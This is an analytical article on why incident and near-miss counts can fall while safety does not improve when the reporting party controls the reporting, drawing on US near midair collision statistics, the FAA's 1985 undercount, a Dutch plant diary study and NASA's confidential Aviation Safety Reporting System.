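# Reliability of incident and near-miss statistics when the reporters control the reporting

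## How an incident count is made, and how it can fall while safety does not improve

Airlines, railways, hospitals and chemical plants keep records of events that harmed someone or nearly did. An *incident* is an event that caused harm or broke a safety rule, under the reporting system's own definition. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation uses *occurrence* for accidents, incidents and other safety-related events. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs reporting in civil aviation, defines an occurrence as any safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if left uncorrected.

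The official purpose of such records is learning. Under the regulation, the sole objective of occurrence reporting is to prevent accidents and incidents. But people can also count the records and conclude that a year with fewer incidents than the last was safer. Whether that conclusion follows depends on how an event gets into the total and who decides whether to count it.

The word "incident" covers different things in different systems. *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004), a study of a Dutch chemical plant, uses it for accidents, near misses and dangerous situations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news articles, includes alleged harms and near harms. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents counts an event as an incident only if harm followed, and classifies an event that could plausibly have led to harm as a "hazard".

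### Voluntary, mandatory and reporter-controlled

No rule requires voluntary reporting, so the reporter decides whether to file. Mandatory reporting requires named people or organisations to file once an event reaches a *reporting threshold*, the severity or type at which a report becomes due. Counts from either kind of reporting can be incomplete.

European aviation law requires pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic controllers and ground handlers to report listed kinds of occurrence within 72 hours. They normally report to the organisation they work for, which then has another 72 hours to inform the authority. Both periods start when the person or organisation becomes aware of the event, so the duty does not cover events that nobody noticed. The employer designates the people who collect and evaluate the reports. European Union legislators provided for penalties against a person who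 intentionally withholds a report if someone else's report mentions that person, so the threat is weak when nobody else reports.

Such a system is mandatory but still *reporter-controlled*, meaning that the party whose safety the count is supposed to measure decides what to look for, what to file and how to classify it. *Independent detection* instead finds events through sources the reporter does not control, such as radar, outside logs or the affected party. A legal duty makes it riskier not to report, but it does not provide independent detection. In *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers*, Etienne (2010) studied a high-hazard chemical plant in France that failed to report events to its regulator although state rules asked it to, and looked mainly to the managers' motivations for an explanation.

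### The count as a product

Three quantities determine how many reports to expect in a year:

**expected count = exposure × event rate × reporting probability**

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which events can happen, such as flights, miles driven or runs of an AI agent. The *event rate* is the number of events per unit of exposure, reported or not. The *reporting probability* is the chance that an event ends up in the count. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI, noting that a raw count combines how likely people are to report, how widely systems are deployed and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure.

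Suppose an airline operates 100,000 flights in a year and has 1,000 events. Staff report half of them, which gives 500 reports. The next year the airline operates the same number of flights, but events rise by 20% to 1,200 and staff report only 30% of them. The number of reports falls by 28% to 360, even though there were more events.

The count can just as easily rise while safety improves. If events fall from 1,000 to 800 while the share that staff report rises from half to three quarters, the count rises from 500 to 600.

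A significance test would show that something had changed, but not whether flying had become safer or people were reporting a smaller share of events. If events arrive independently of one another, chance typically moves a yearly count of 500 by about 22 either way (the square root of 500), so a fall of 140 is far too large to be luck.

Dividing by exposure does not solve the problem either, because it gives reports per flight rather than events per flight. Over 100,000 flights, 360 reports is the expected count from 360 events if staff report every one, from 720 if they report half, from 1,200 if they report 30% and from 3,600 if they report 10%. More reports of the same kind cannot narrow this range, because the expected count depends only on the product of the event rate and the reporting probability. To separate the two, an analyst needs information from outside the reporting system,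 such as independent detection or a second incomplete list of events. The overlap between the two lists can be used to estimate the total, a method called capture-recapture.

A rise in reports is also hard to interpret. For the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), a contractor used data from 2009 to 2015 to forecast how many occurrence reports would have been filed through 2019 without the new law, adjusting for traffic and other background variables. Actual reports exceeded the forecast in all the aviation domains under reporting duties, and the Commission called this an improvement in reporting. That is probably right, because the law had just broadened the reporting duties and added protection for reporters. But adjusting for traffic only accounts for exposure, and a jump in the event rate would have produced the same excess. Anyone who attributes a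 rise in reports to better reporting should be ready to attribute a fall to worse reporting, until other evidence shows whether reporting or the event rate changed.

### Six places where an event can drop out

The reporting probability is itself a product. Mengesha and colleagues describe the way into a public AI incident database as a funnel with six filters, and the same sequence fits a report from a cockpit or a control room:

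1. **Detection.** Someone, or some instrument, notices that something happened.
2. **Recognition** (Mengesha and colleagues call it attribution). Someone understands what kind of event it was: a failure of the AI system, for example, and not a user's mistake.
3. **Recording.** Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture.** The database picks up the report.
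6. **Fit with the definition.** The event falls within what the database counts.

An event must pass all six stages to be counted, so the reporting probability is the chance of passing the first, times the chance of passing the second given the first, and so on. If 89% of events get through each stage, about half reach the count. If 82% do, about 30% reach it. A loss of seven percentage points at each stage is therefore enough to produce the fall from 50% to 30% in the worked example, and a manager who inspected any one stage might see nothing worth mentioning.

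Some kinds of event are also more likely to be reported than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect AI incident databases to catch acute, dramatic harms to well-resourced English speakers and to miss slow, diffuse ones, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes for years without anyone identifying the pattern. A single reporting probability for a whole system is therefore an average over kinds of event that may have very different chances of being reported.

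### The case for reading trends anyway

We can compare raw counts from two years without knowing the reporting probability, provided it is the same in both, because it cancels when we divide the second year's expected count by the first year's. If staff report half of 1,000 events and then half of 1,200, the count goes from 500 to 600, which matches the true rise of 20%. If they reported 5% each time, the expected counts would be 50 and 60, which give the same trend but are noisier. Mengesha and colleagues base part of their method on this argument, writing that stable biases cancel out across periods, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol".

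The argument is valid, and it explains why a badly incomplete count can still be informative if the condition holds. An analyst can keep the last two stages of the funnel constant by searching the same database with the same query and definition every year. The earlier stages depend on the people who see the event, write it down and pass it on, and the analyst's protocol does not keep their habits constant.

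The apparent trend in incidents equals the true trend multiplied by the change in reporting probability, so a small change in reporting is enough to produce a small apparent trend. If the reporting probability falls from 50% to 47.5% in a year, the count falls by 5% even if safety has not changed. Ten years of the same proportional decline would lower the reporting probability to about 30%.

The condition can also fail without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose the airline's 1,000 events are 500 conspicuous ones, of which staff report 80%, and 500 inconspicuous ones, of which they report 20%. That makes 400 reports plus 100. The next year there are 200 conspicuous events and 1,000 inconspicuous ones, and staff report the same share of each kind, which makes 160 plus 200. Reports again fall from 500 to 360, while events rise from 1,000 to 1,200. So the mix of events has to stay constant,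 as well as the reporting probability for each kind, and a change of technology tends to alter the mix.

### What moves the reporting probability

When the measured party controls the reporting, there are specific reasons to expect the count to drift, and the best known is fear of punishment. Johnson's *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter of a handbook on reporting systems, recounts a Danish case from 2000. Safety researchers had observed that Denmark received far fewer occurrence reports from air traffic control than Sweden, which would make Denmark look safer if the reports were read as a measure of safety. Then the chair of the Danish controllers' association said on national television that controllers were not reporting losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer to each other than the rules allow, because they feared retribution and disclosure. In 2001 the Danish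 government proposed a law to make confidential, non-punitive reporting possible. The chair spoke for an interested party and put no figure on the missing reports, so the episode cannot show how much of the gap with Sweden came from underreporting, but it does show that a change in the law might move the count by itself. An *immunity* or safe harbour, which is a promise to reduce or waive punishment for people who report, should raise the count, and a well-publicised prosecution should lower it.

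Concern for reputation can lead governments to withhold data. The European Commission notes that, under the directive that preceded the 2014 regulation, member states held data back from the shared European repository for fear that others would use it for benchmarking, that is, comparing safety performance for commercial and marketing purposes. Legislators therefore wrote into the regulation's preamble that nobody should use the exchanged information to set benchmarks for safety performance. If candid reporters are penalized in such comparisons, everyone has a motive to report less before the next one.

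Targets strengthen that motive. A manager whose bonus or contract depends on a low count can secure one by preventing incidents or by discouraging reports, and discouraging reports may well be easier.

The incident count depends on how hard an operator looks, even if it has no motive to conceal anything. An operator will find more events if it installs better monitoring and fewer if it cuts its monitoring team, and in both cases it will meet a reporting duty that starts only when it becomes aware of an event. The European Commission found that aviation organisations with less mature reporting and analysis systems identified fewer safety hazards than those with more mature ones. Judging danger by the number of identified hazards would make the less mature organisations appear safer.

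Definitions of what to report also vary. Before 2015, the scope of reporting differed between member states, so reporting levels differed too. If a single operator raises its reporting threshold from one year to the next, its own counts differ for the same reason. *Reporting delay*, the time between an event and its appearance in the count, can also create a false impression of progress. The most recent period nearly always seems quiet because some of its reports have not yet arrived.

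These pressures do not push the count permanently in one direction. A scandal, for example, can make staff more watchful and raise the count for a year or two. But several of the pressures probably grow when events become more frequent, because a bad year brings more scrutiny, blame and anxiety about the next figures. Where that happens, the probability that an event is reported falls as the event rate rises, and each change hides the other in the count.

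### A trusted system that missed workers' own errors

Workers can leave their own errors unreported even when they trust the reporting system, so fear does not fully explain underreporting. Van der Schaaf and Kanse describe a chemical plant in the Netherlands, with about 200 employees, where this trust existed. Its near-miss reporting system had run for some seven years with guaranteed freedom from punishment, and employees and contract workers filed about two reports a day. Yet when Kanse and colleagues reanalysed 50 of those reports, they found very few in which workers reported their own errors, even errors that had been corrected before they had any consequences.

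To find out why, the researchers asked one of the plant's five shifts to keep confidential diaries outside the normal reporting system for 15 working days, and 21 of its 24 operators took part. Whenever they recovered from an error of their own, they filled in a form saying whether they would normally have reported it and, if not, why. The diaries recorded 33 recoveries, three of which the operators would normally have reported. This one shift averaged just over two recoveries per working day, roughly the rate at which the entire plant filed reports about events of every kind.

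The operators gave reasons for 25 of the others, 32 in all, and none was fear or shame. They wrote that the event held no lesson, that the system was not meant for such things, that they had made the mistake and the recovery themselves, or that the mistake had no consequences. A few gave other reasons, such as being too busy. Some of the plant's managers and safety staff were surprised, because they had expected fear or shame to play a part, or a belief that the errors could not have done much damage. But the operators judged the potential consequences to be, on average, as serious as those of the incidents that normally went into the system.

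Three in 33 is a rough figure from one shift, based on a hypothetical question, and the diaries left out errors that no one noticed. Even so, it is enough to show that users can trust a reporting system and file many reports while leaving out most events of one kind, because they have agreed among themselves what the system is for. Van der Schaaf and Kanse hoped the plant would change this by running a programme to persuade operators that recoveries were worth reporting. If it had succeeded, the near-miss count would have risen without any increase in errors.

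### Checking the severe share

One check on a falling count uses only the reports themselves. People are more likely to leave a minor event unreported than a severe one. Lawton and Parker, cited by van der Schaaf and Kanse, found that health care professionals were more likely to report when a patient had been harmed and that near misses were likely to go unreported. So if a count falls because people have stopped reporting, minor events should disappear first, and severe events should make up a larger share of the remaining reports. If safety has improved at all levels of severity, that share should stay about the same.

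In this version of the airline example, one event in ten is severe, and staff report 90% of severe events every year. The first column below shows the first year, and the other three show different possible second years, each with 360 reports.

| | First year | Minor events go unreported | The same, and staff downgrade 43 severe reports | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 720 |
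| Reports graded severe | 90 | 108 | 65 | 65 |
| Reports graded minor | 410 | 252 | 295 | 295 |
| Total reports | 500 | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Severe share | 18% | 30% | 18% | 18% |

The check works in the second column. The severe share rises from 18% to 30%, and the number of severe reports rises by 20%, which matches the true increase in events.

A higher share of severe incidents is a reason to suspect under-reporting but does not prove it, because the share can also reflect a real difference in the work. Johnson gives figures for the United States rail system from 1997 to 2000. Railroad employees on duty suffered 119 deaths and 33,738 reported injuries, or one death for about 284 injuries. Contractors suffered 31 deaths and 1,466 injuries, or one for about 47 (the chapter prints 77, which does not match its own totals). Contractors may have been more reluctant to report injuries or may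 have done more dangerous jobs, and the ratio is consistent with either explanation.

A steady share of severe events is even weaker evidence, since it reassures only if minor events are the first to go unreported. That is plausible where people stay silent because a report seems pointless or takes too long. It is less plausible where they are afraid. Leape, whom Johnson quotes on medicine, observes that punishment usually depends on how serious the injury was, not how serious the error was, so people have the most reason to hide the worst events, if they can. The operators in the Dutch diaries also left out events whose potential consequences were as serious as usual, because nothing had actually happened. On a scale that grades events by what *could* have happened, such omissions would spread over all the grades and leave the share of severe events unchanged.

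Reclassifying severe incidents as minor defeats the check. According to Johnson, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control, was concerned that controllers and pilots would significantly downgrade the severity of what they reported in countries where a report could lead to prosecution. This was a concern rather than a measurement. If staff regrade 43 of the 108 severe reports in the table as minor, the third column matches the fourth in every line except the first, which nobody can observe. The severe share is therefore useful only where the severity grade rests on a fact that the reporter cannot adjust, such as a death or a hospital admission.

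## Near midair collision reports in the United States, 1968 to 2011

Pilots in the United States have reported near midair collisions to the government since the 1950s. Officials have since changed the protection they offer reporters and the way they log reports, and in 1985 they discovered that their published totals were far too low. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the country's air traffic control and also keeps the count. It defines a near midair collision as an incident in which aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and could have collided, or any case, regardless of distance, in which a crew member officially reports a collision hazard (quoted in Oster and Zorn, 1989, *Incident Data and Aviation Safety*).

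### Immunity from 1968 to 1971

The Civil Aeronautics Board, then the regulator, first protected reporters in 1956. It promised to keep their identities confidential and not to use their reports to start disciplinary proceedings, though it could still punish a violation it learned of in some other way. The FAA's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959) ended this arrangement because the Board had concluded that further reports would only repeat what it already knew. FAA staff would instead investigate each case and recommend corrective or enforcement action.

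By the end of 1967 the FAA had information that many incidents might be going unreported because the people involved feared enforcement. In response, it announced in a circular, *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), that from 1 January 1968 it would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report or a later investigation revealed a violation. One pilot's report would also protect the other pilot and the controller. The FAA would also withhold the report and the names from the public on written request.

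The FAA planned this as a one-year study but extended it until the end of 1971. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains the second extension. The 1968 study had led to changes meant to reduce the danger of collisions, and the agency wanted to measure their effect under the same reporting policy. Mengesha and colleagues make the same argument for AI databases, that reports can show change over time if their biases stay stable. In this case, the FAA controlled the reporting policy, one of the conditions that had to stay stable.

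The FAA ended the immunity on 31 December 1971 because later data had confirmed the first report's findings, according to the agency's historical chronology, as quoted on a former controller's blog in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). Officials had followed the same reasoning in 1959. This reasoning makes sense if the reports are meant to teach people about causes, since there is little point in collecting more reports of the same causes. But ending the immunity interrupts any series of counts, because a pilot who had broken a rule had less reason to file in January 1972 than in December 1971. The FAA softened the change by promising in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) that its response to reports would be corrective and not disciplinary.

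How far immunity raised the count is unknown. Neither the FAA's circulars nor its chronology gives yearly totals for the years before, during and after the policy. *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a report by a Congressional Research Service specialist, has a table of yearly totals, but it begins only in 1973. Even a complete series would be hard to interpret, because the FAA also changed the reporting procedure in January 1968. Until then, controllers had asked pilots who complained vaguely over the radio whether they intended to file an official report. Controllers then stopped asking, and pilots had to declare a near midair collision themselves. That could have lowered the count while immunity raised it.

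The hazardous near misses reported in 1968 also tended to happen in different places from that year's midair collisions. The FAA found that most of the reported near misses it judged hazardous had happened in congested airspace near large airports with air traffic control. Two weeks later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published a study of the 38 midair collisions of 1968. Most of those had happened in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. Both findings could be right, because busy airspace may produce many close passes that end safely. But private pilots at small airfields may also have reported near misses less often, or never seen the other aircraft, in which case immunity could not have led them to report.

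According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), people in aviation who had supplied information to the programme believed that the FAA had manipulated or omitted data and had not shared the results with them. When the FAA offered wider immunity in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed the offer, and the agency brought in NASA to receive the reports instead.

### The falling count after the controllers' strike

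In 1981 President Reagan dismissed about 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, roughly three quarters of the workforce. Over the next few years, as Moore recounts, the FAA frequently cited a declining number of near midair collision reports as a sign that the system was as safe as before the strike, or safer. In January 1985 its administrator, Donald Engen, released a report stating that near midair collisions had fallen by 50% in four and a half years, from 568 in 1980 to 299 in 1984. (The totals themselves give 47%.)

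The Aviation Consumer Action Project, founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, doubted this. It used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain raw field reports from three of the FAA's nine regions. The Los Angeles Times, in *Assails 'Cooking of Statistics'* (1985), reported that the group found 566 near collisions in 1983 and 1984, and that the FAA had set aside at least 102 of them as "unconfirmed" or as "operational errors", a separate category for lapses in air traffic control. The FAA's published total for the whole country over those two years was 585, suspiciously close to the count from three regions alone.

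This happened because of how the FAA entered reports. A field office was supposed to forward each pilot's report to headquarters in Washington, but nobody logged it in the database until an inspector had investigated it. After the group's disclosure, the FAA examined its procedure and found that inspectors had never investigated some reports and that others had never reached headquarters.

In these cases the pilots had filed reports, but the reports disappeared inside the FAA, the agency whose performance the count was used to judge. Promising pilots immunity could not have recovered them. Nader suspected that the FAA wanted to prove the skies were as safe as before the strike. An FAA spokesman denied any cover-up and called it "a paper-work and accounting problem". The figures would look the same either way. If only cleared reports count, and reports arrive faster than inspectors clear them,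 the total can fall while pilots are filing more.

The FAA later raised its total for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its total for 1984 from 299 to 589. The original figures had left out 189 reports in 1983, or 40% of the revised total, and 290 in 1984, or 49%. Reporting delay probably explains some of the higher share in 1984, because Engen released his figures just after the year ended, but it does not explain the 1983 gap well. The revisions added 479 reports in all, about five times as many as the consumer group had found in three regions.

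The corrected figures showed that reports rose by 4% between 1980, when there were 568, and 1984, instead of falling by 47%. The increase between 1983 and 1984 was 24%, not the published 5%, while air traffic operations grew by only 8%, according to Oster and Zorn's figures. Moore writes that the consumer group proved, and the FAA later acknowledged, that near misses had been rising steadily since the strike.

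That last claim is a little too strong. A later official table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, still gives 568 for 1980, the figure Engen used, so the FAA seems never to have added missing reports for that year. If the old procedure had also lost 40% of the reports in 1980, pilots would have filed about 950 that year, more than in 1984. The revision showed that the FAA had no basis for claiming a fall and that reports were increasing by 1984, but it could not show whether flying had become more dangerous since before the strike.

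### A new procedure and a rising count

From January 1985, Engen required field offices to forward every preliminary report to a central point in Washington as soon as possible. Staff there logged each report on arrival, and inspectors then had 90 days to investigate it. A slow inspector could still delay the grading of an event but could no longer keep it out of the total. The FAA also began to count controllers' errors and pilots' deviations from instructions that had brought aircraft within 500 feet of each other. Pilots and crew members reported 758 of the 777 near midair collisions counted for 1985.

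The FAA now insisted that nobody could compare figures from before and after 1985. The two additional sources supplied only 19 of the 777 cases, which are easy to subtract. The new way of logging reports affects the comparison far more, and the FAA's emphasis on reporting may too, so the agency had a good argument. The same argument also weakens the FAA's own earlier claim, because comparing 1980 with 1984 also assumes that the probability of reporting stayed constant.

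Pilots' reports kept rising, to 840 in 1986 and 1,063 in 1987. *Near-Collision Reports Tied to Airlines Up 50%* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that safety officials disagreed about what the increase meant. Jim Burnett, who chaired the NTSB, said that travellers had faced a higher risk of collision that summer. The FAA had used the same statistics as an indicator of safety when they were falling, but T. Allan McArtor, by then its head, replied that such statistics, taken by themselves, "are not good indicators of exposure to risk".

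McArtor's general point was sound, and Moore reports that safety specialists mostly agreed with it. The FAA counted a near miss whenever a pilot believed one had occurred, whatever the actual distance. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the difficulties in *Air Traffic Control* (1989). Crews can fail to see another aircraft because of cloud, its angle of approach, the design of their own cockpit or their workload. They can also report a near miss with an aircraft that they had in sight all along. Fright, experience and the relative size of the two aircraft affect how near the other aircraft seems to have been and what the pilot reports. A report stayed in the yearly total even when an investigation found no danger of collision.

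The counts were also a poor guide to actual collisions. In 1985, reports rose by 29%, but the 24 midair collisions that year were the second lowest number in 20 years, and none involved an airliner. Oster and Zorn calculated a correlation of 0.44 between yearly reports to the FAA and yearly collisions, and of 0.71 when they counted only the most serious reports. But they had only five years of data, and even a correlation of 0.71 can easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

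The rise in reports can be broken down by severity. FAA inspectors grade a near miss as "critical" if only chance prevented a collision, which usually means a separation of less than 100 feet. They grade it as "potential" if a collision would probably have occurred had neither pilot acted, and as "no hazard" if a collision was unlikely even if neither pilot had acted. In the table below, the figures for 1983 to 1987 come from Oster and Zorn, and those for later years come from the official table.

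| Year | Pilots' reports | Critical | Critical share | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 475 | 97 | 20% | 9 |
| 1984 | 589 | 127 | 22% | 30 |
| 1985 | 758 | 180 | 24% | 22 |
| 1986 | 840 | 162 | 19% | 11 |
| 1987 | 1,063 | 171 | 16% | 127 |
| 1990 | 454 | 74 | 16% | 0 |
| 1993 | 254 | 35 | 14% | 0 |
| 1999 | 257 | 28 | 11% | 64 |
| 2011 | 102 | 14 | 14% | 24 |

Between 1985 and 1987 the total number of reports rose by 305, while the number of critical reports fell by nine. Reports graded "no hazard" rose by 78% and those graded "potential" by 25%. We would expect roughly this pattern if pilots had started to report encounters they would previously have left unreported. In August 1986 an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, and the FAA listed the publicity among the likely influences on that year's reports.

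The NTSB had pointed to a more worrying increase in critical near misses involving commercial aircraft, from 36 in 1985 to 48 in 1986. It called the increase "most significant" and considered it when recommending a reduction in summer traffic. But if such events occur independently, two years with the same underlying risk would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

Near midair collision reports to NASA's confidential reporting system fell 30%, from 530 in 1984 to 371 in 1987, while reports to the FAA rose 80%. Fewer than 10% of the FAA's cases also appeared in NASA's database. Since pilots in the same airspace supplied both counts, changes in who reported, and to whom, must explain much of at least one trend.

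### The long fall to 2011

The rise ended in 1987. GAO gives a total of 1,058 reports for that year, slightly below Oster and Zorn's figure, and 712 for 1988. This time the FAA did not conclude that the drop in reports reflected a lower risk of collision. The annual total fell to 454 in 1990, 239 in 2000, and 102 in 2011.

From 1985 to 2011 the number of reports fell by 87%. Critical reports fell by 92%, from 180 to 14, so their share of the total dropped from 24% to 14%. Under the severity check, a loss of only minor reports would have raised that share, so the drop seems at first to favour a real improvement, particularly in the worst encounters.

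However, the result depends heavily on the starting year. Most of the drop in the critical share took place between 1985 and 1987, when the total was rising. As the total fell from its 1987 peak to 102 reports in 2011, the critical share went only from 16% to 14%, a difference that chance could produce with so few reports in the final year. This is consistent with fewer close encounters of every kind, but also with pilots becoming less willing to report encounters of every kind.

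Unclassified reports add some doubt about the final figure. Inspectors left 3% of reports unclassified in 1985 and 24% in 2011, because the evidence was insufficient or unusual or the investigation was unfinished. If ten of the 24 unclassified reports from 2011 belonged in the critical group, that group's share would return to 24%. But unclassified reports probably do not explain the whole decline, because inspectors classified every report from 1990 to 1993 and the critical share was already between 14% and 16%.

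A more serious weakness is that the grade often depends on the pilot's own estimate of distance. The FAA wanted radar plots to verify the estimate, but in 1989, according to GAO, the New York and Los Angeles radar facilities supplied them only on request, and the one at Chicago O'Hare could not supply them. Radar would not always have helped, because the recordings might not show an aircraft without a working transponder, the device that answers radar signals.

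#### Collision-avoidance equipment

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System is the most obvious change that could have actually reduced near midair collisions. It warns pilots of nearby aircraft that have working transponders, and the version airlines adopted also tells them to climb or descend. Congress required it on airliners with more than 30 passenger seats after 30 December 1991.

Most of the decline came too early for this to be the main cause. Reports fell from 1,058 in 1987 to 348 in 1991, about three quarters of the entire decline to 2011. Airlines had been testing the system since 1987, but tests alone could hardly have eliminated two thirds of all reports.

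The equipment does seem to have reduced reports once it became compulsory. In the official table, near misses involving aircraft that operate under the main airline rules fell from 117 in 1991 to 76 in 1992 and 60 in 1993, a drop of almost half. All other reports went from 231 to 235 and then to 194, a drop of 16%. If pilots in general had lost interest in reporting, there would be no particular reason for airline cases to fall so much faster just then. The timing and the group affected both fit the new equipment, though the difference amounts to a few dozen reports a year, in a decline of more than 900.

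The FAA had earlier taken other measures, extending the areas in which aircraft had to carry altitude-reporting transponders and redrawing the controlled airspace around busy airports. In Los Angeles, it raised the ceiling of that airspace in 1987 and opened two routes through it for pilots flying by sight in 1988. A before-and-after analysis found that reported near misses there became less frequent and occurred in different places, and that a smaller proportion involved commercial carriers. GAO counted this as a successful use of the data. The change in location makes that conclusion more convincing, because a general reluctance to report would not obviously change where the remaining reported incidents occurred. FAA studies of an East Coast rerouting plan and of tougher penalties were inconclusive.

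#### Other places to report, and reasons not to

Those penalties could have reduced reporting. Before the Cerritos collision, the FAA mostly sent warning letters to pilots who entered the controlled airspace around major airports without permission. Shortly afterwards, it began suspending their licences for at least 60 days. A pilot who had entered such airspace without permission and nearly hit another aircraft then had a strong reason not to tell the FAA, because it could use the findings of its investigation as evidence against him. NASA's system offered him limited immunity for reporting the same incident.

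NASA's system had been running since 1976, so its existence alone cannot explain a decline that began in 1988. Pilots would have had to shift their reports from the FAA to NASA at about that time, and the new penalties make such a shift plausible. But NASA's near midair collision reports were falling up to 1987, when Oster and Zorn's figures end. Diversion would be a good explanation if NASA's numbers rose after 1987 by roughly as much as the FAA's fell, but not if both fell.

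The NTSB added another reporting channel much later. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an NTSB rule requires reports of certain instructions from the collision-avoidance system, with a dedicated email address for them. The Board was still reviewing comments on the proposed rule in 2005. By then, reports to the FAA had already fallen to 137 a year, so the rule could have affected only the last part of the series.

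The data source and the airline category also changed during the series. The table's totals for 1980 and 1985 come from an FAA statistical handbook, and those from 1990 onwards come from a database query, with a warning that voluntary reports may not be representative. In March 1997 the airline category expanded to include aircraft with as few as ten seats, which makes airline figures from before and after that date hard to compare.

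There is reasonable evidence that collision-avoidance equipment on airliners modestly reduced reports in 1992 and 1993, and suggestive evidence that the airspace changes in Los Angeles also reduced them. Safer airspace, fading publicity after Cerritos, harsher penalties and a preference for reporting to NASA could each have contributed to the much larger fall between 1987 and 1991, but we can't determine from the FAA's reports how much each did.

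## NASA's confidential reporting system and the survey meant to supply rates

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 15 April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to describe mistakes and hazards in confidence, and by April 2026 they had submitted more than 2.3 million reports. The system's designers mainly wanted to learn why people make errors. NASA later tried a separate survey of pilots to find out how often unsafe events happen.

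### Why the FAA handed its reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport in Virginia struck a mountain, and 92 people died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

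The FAA started a national reporting programme the following spring. It offered to waive punishment for people who reported an incident promptly and for others involved in it, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. Many people in aviation distrusted the offer. Reynard, writing as director of ASRS in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, explains that people hesitate to describe their own errors to an authority that can discipline them. The FAA has agreed, saying in a statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme.

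NASA had no power to regulate or punish pilots, so the FAA asked it to design a new system and to receive, analyse and anonymise the reports. Pilots' associations and the controllers' union agreed to recommend the system to their members after the FAA made small changes, such as keeping airline names out of the database.

Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, according to Eisenbraun, who cites congressional testimony by John Leyden, the president of the controllers' union. The figure is rough, because Leyden was defending the system and there had been few reports before. Still, the true event rate almost certainly didn't change nearly that much in a year. The FAA had already offered a waiver in 1975, so the increase probably came mostly from the change of recipient and the unions' endorsement.

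### From report to database record

The reporting form has a detachable strip that identifies the reporter. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They forward reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name attached. Neither confidentiality nor immunity applies to these reports.

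Experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics analyse the rest. Two of them screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data to the end of 2023. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the reporter. In 1979 analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. Analysts are not allowed to check the account with anyone else, and NASA does not investigate the incidents.

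The analysts then remove anything that could identify the people or companies involved. They return the date-stamped strip to the reporter as proof of filing, and NASA destroys the original report.

Reporters need this proof to claim the FAA's limited waiver. The FAA may still find that they broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licences if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. They must also have no other violation on record from the previous five years, and must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of the date when they should have known about it.

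### The 1979 dispute over immunity

The original waiver was broader, with the FAA waiving punishment for everyone involved in an incident if anyone filed a report within five days. In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, proposed to abolish the waiver while keeping reports anonymous. Reynard describes the two protections involved. *Use immunity* means the FAA will not use a report against the person who filed it. *Transactional immunity* protects that person from punishment for the event itself, even if the FAA learns of it from someone else. Bond wanted to keep use immunity and end transactional immunity.

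He argued that the waiver undermined enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the waiver prevented another 116. He said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also thought the FAA had little to lose, because it already knew about most of the problems from its own sources. Observers or third parties, who presumably needed immunity less, supplied six in ten of the reports about human error.

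Supporters of the waiver disputed claims that it had damaged enforcement. Congressman John Burton, who chaired the subcommittee overseeing the FAA, found that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed. In another 40%, FAA inspectors had noted faults in the agency's equipment or procedures. ASRS managers checked about 3,300 of the FAA's queries from 1978 and found matching reports for only 175.

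The waiver's supporters also pointed out that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement matters. Bond could have used the same figure, since it suggests that nearly all reporters had no penalty to escape. Eisenbraun answers that people often cannot tell whether they have broken a rule, so removing the waiver might discourage far more than 3% of reporters. Eisenbraun adds that reports to the FAA's earlier near-miss programme fell dramatically once it withdrew immunity, but gives no figures.

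Suspicion of the FAA made the dispute worse. The head of the Air Line Pilots Association said that no pilot would describe an incident and then let the FAA build a case on the report, although Bond's proposal would still have prevented the FAA from doing so. Frank Munley, a safety consultant, told Congress that the FAA seemed to want a weaker ASRS because ASRS findings might cast doubt on FAA policy. Burton called ASRS the only truly independent source of information about problems in air traffic control.

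Under the compromise that took effect on 1 July 1979, the waiver protected only people who had filed a report themselves and had no earlier violation. Eisenbraun expected this to change reporting. Several people might now report the same incident, because each needed proof of filing, and people who had already lost their immunity might stop reporting. The first change would raise the number of reports and the second would lower it, even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

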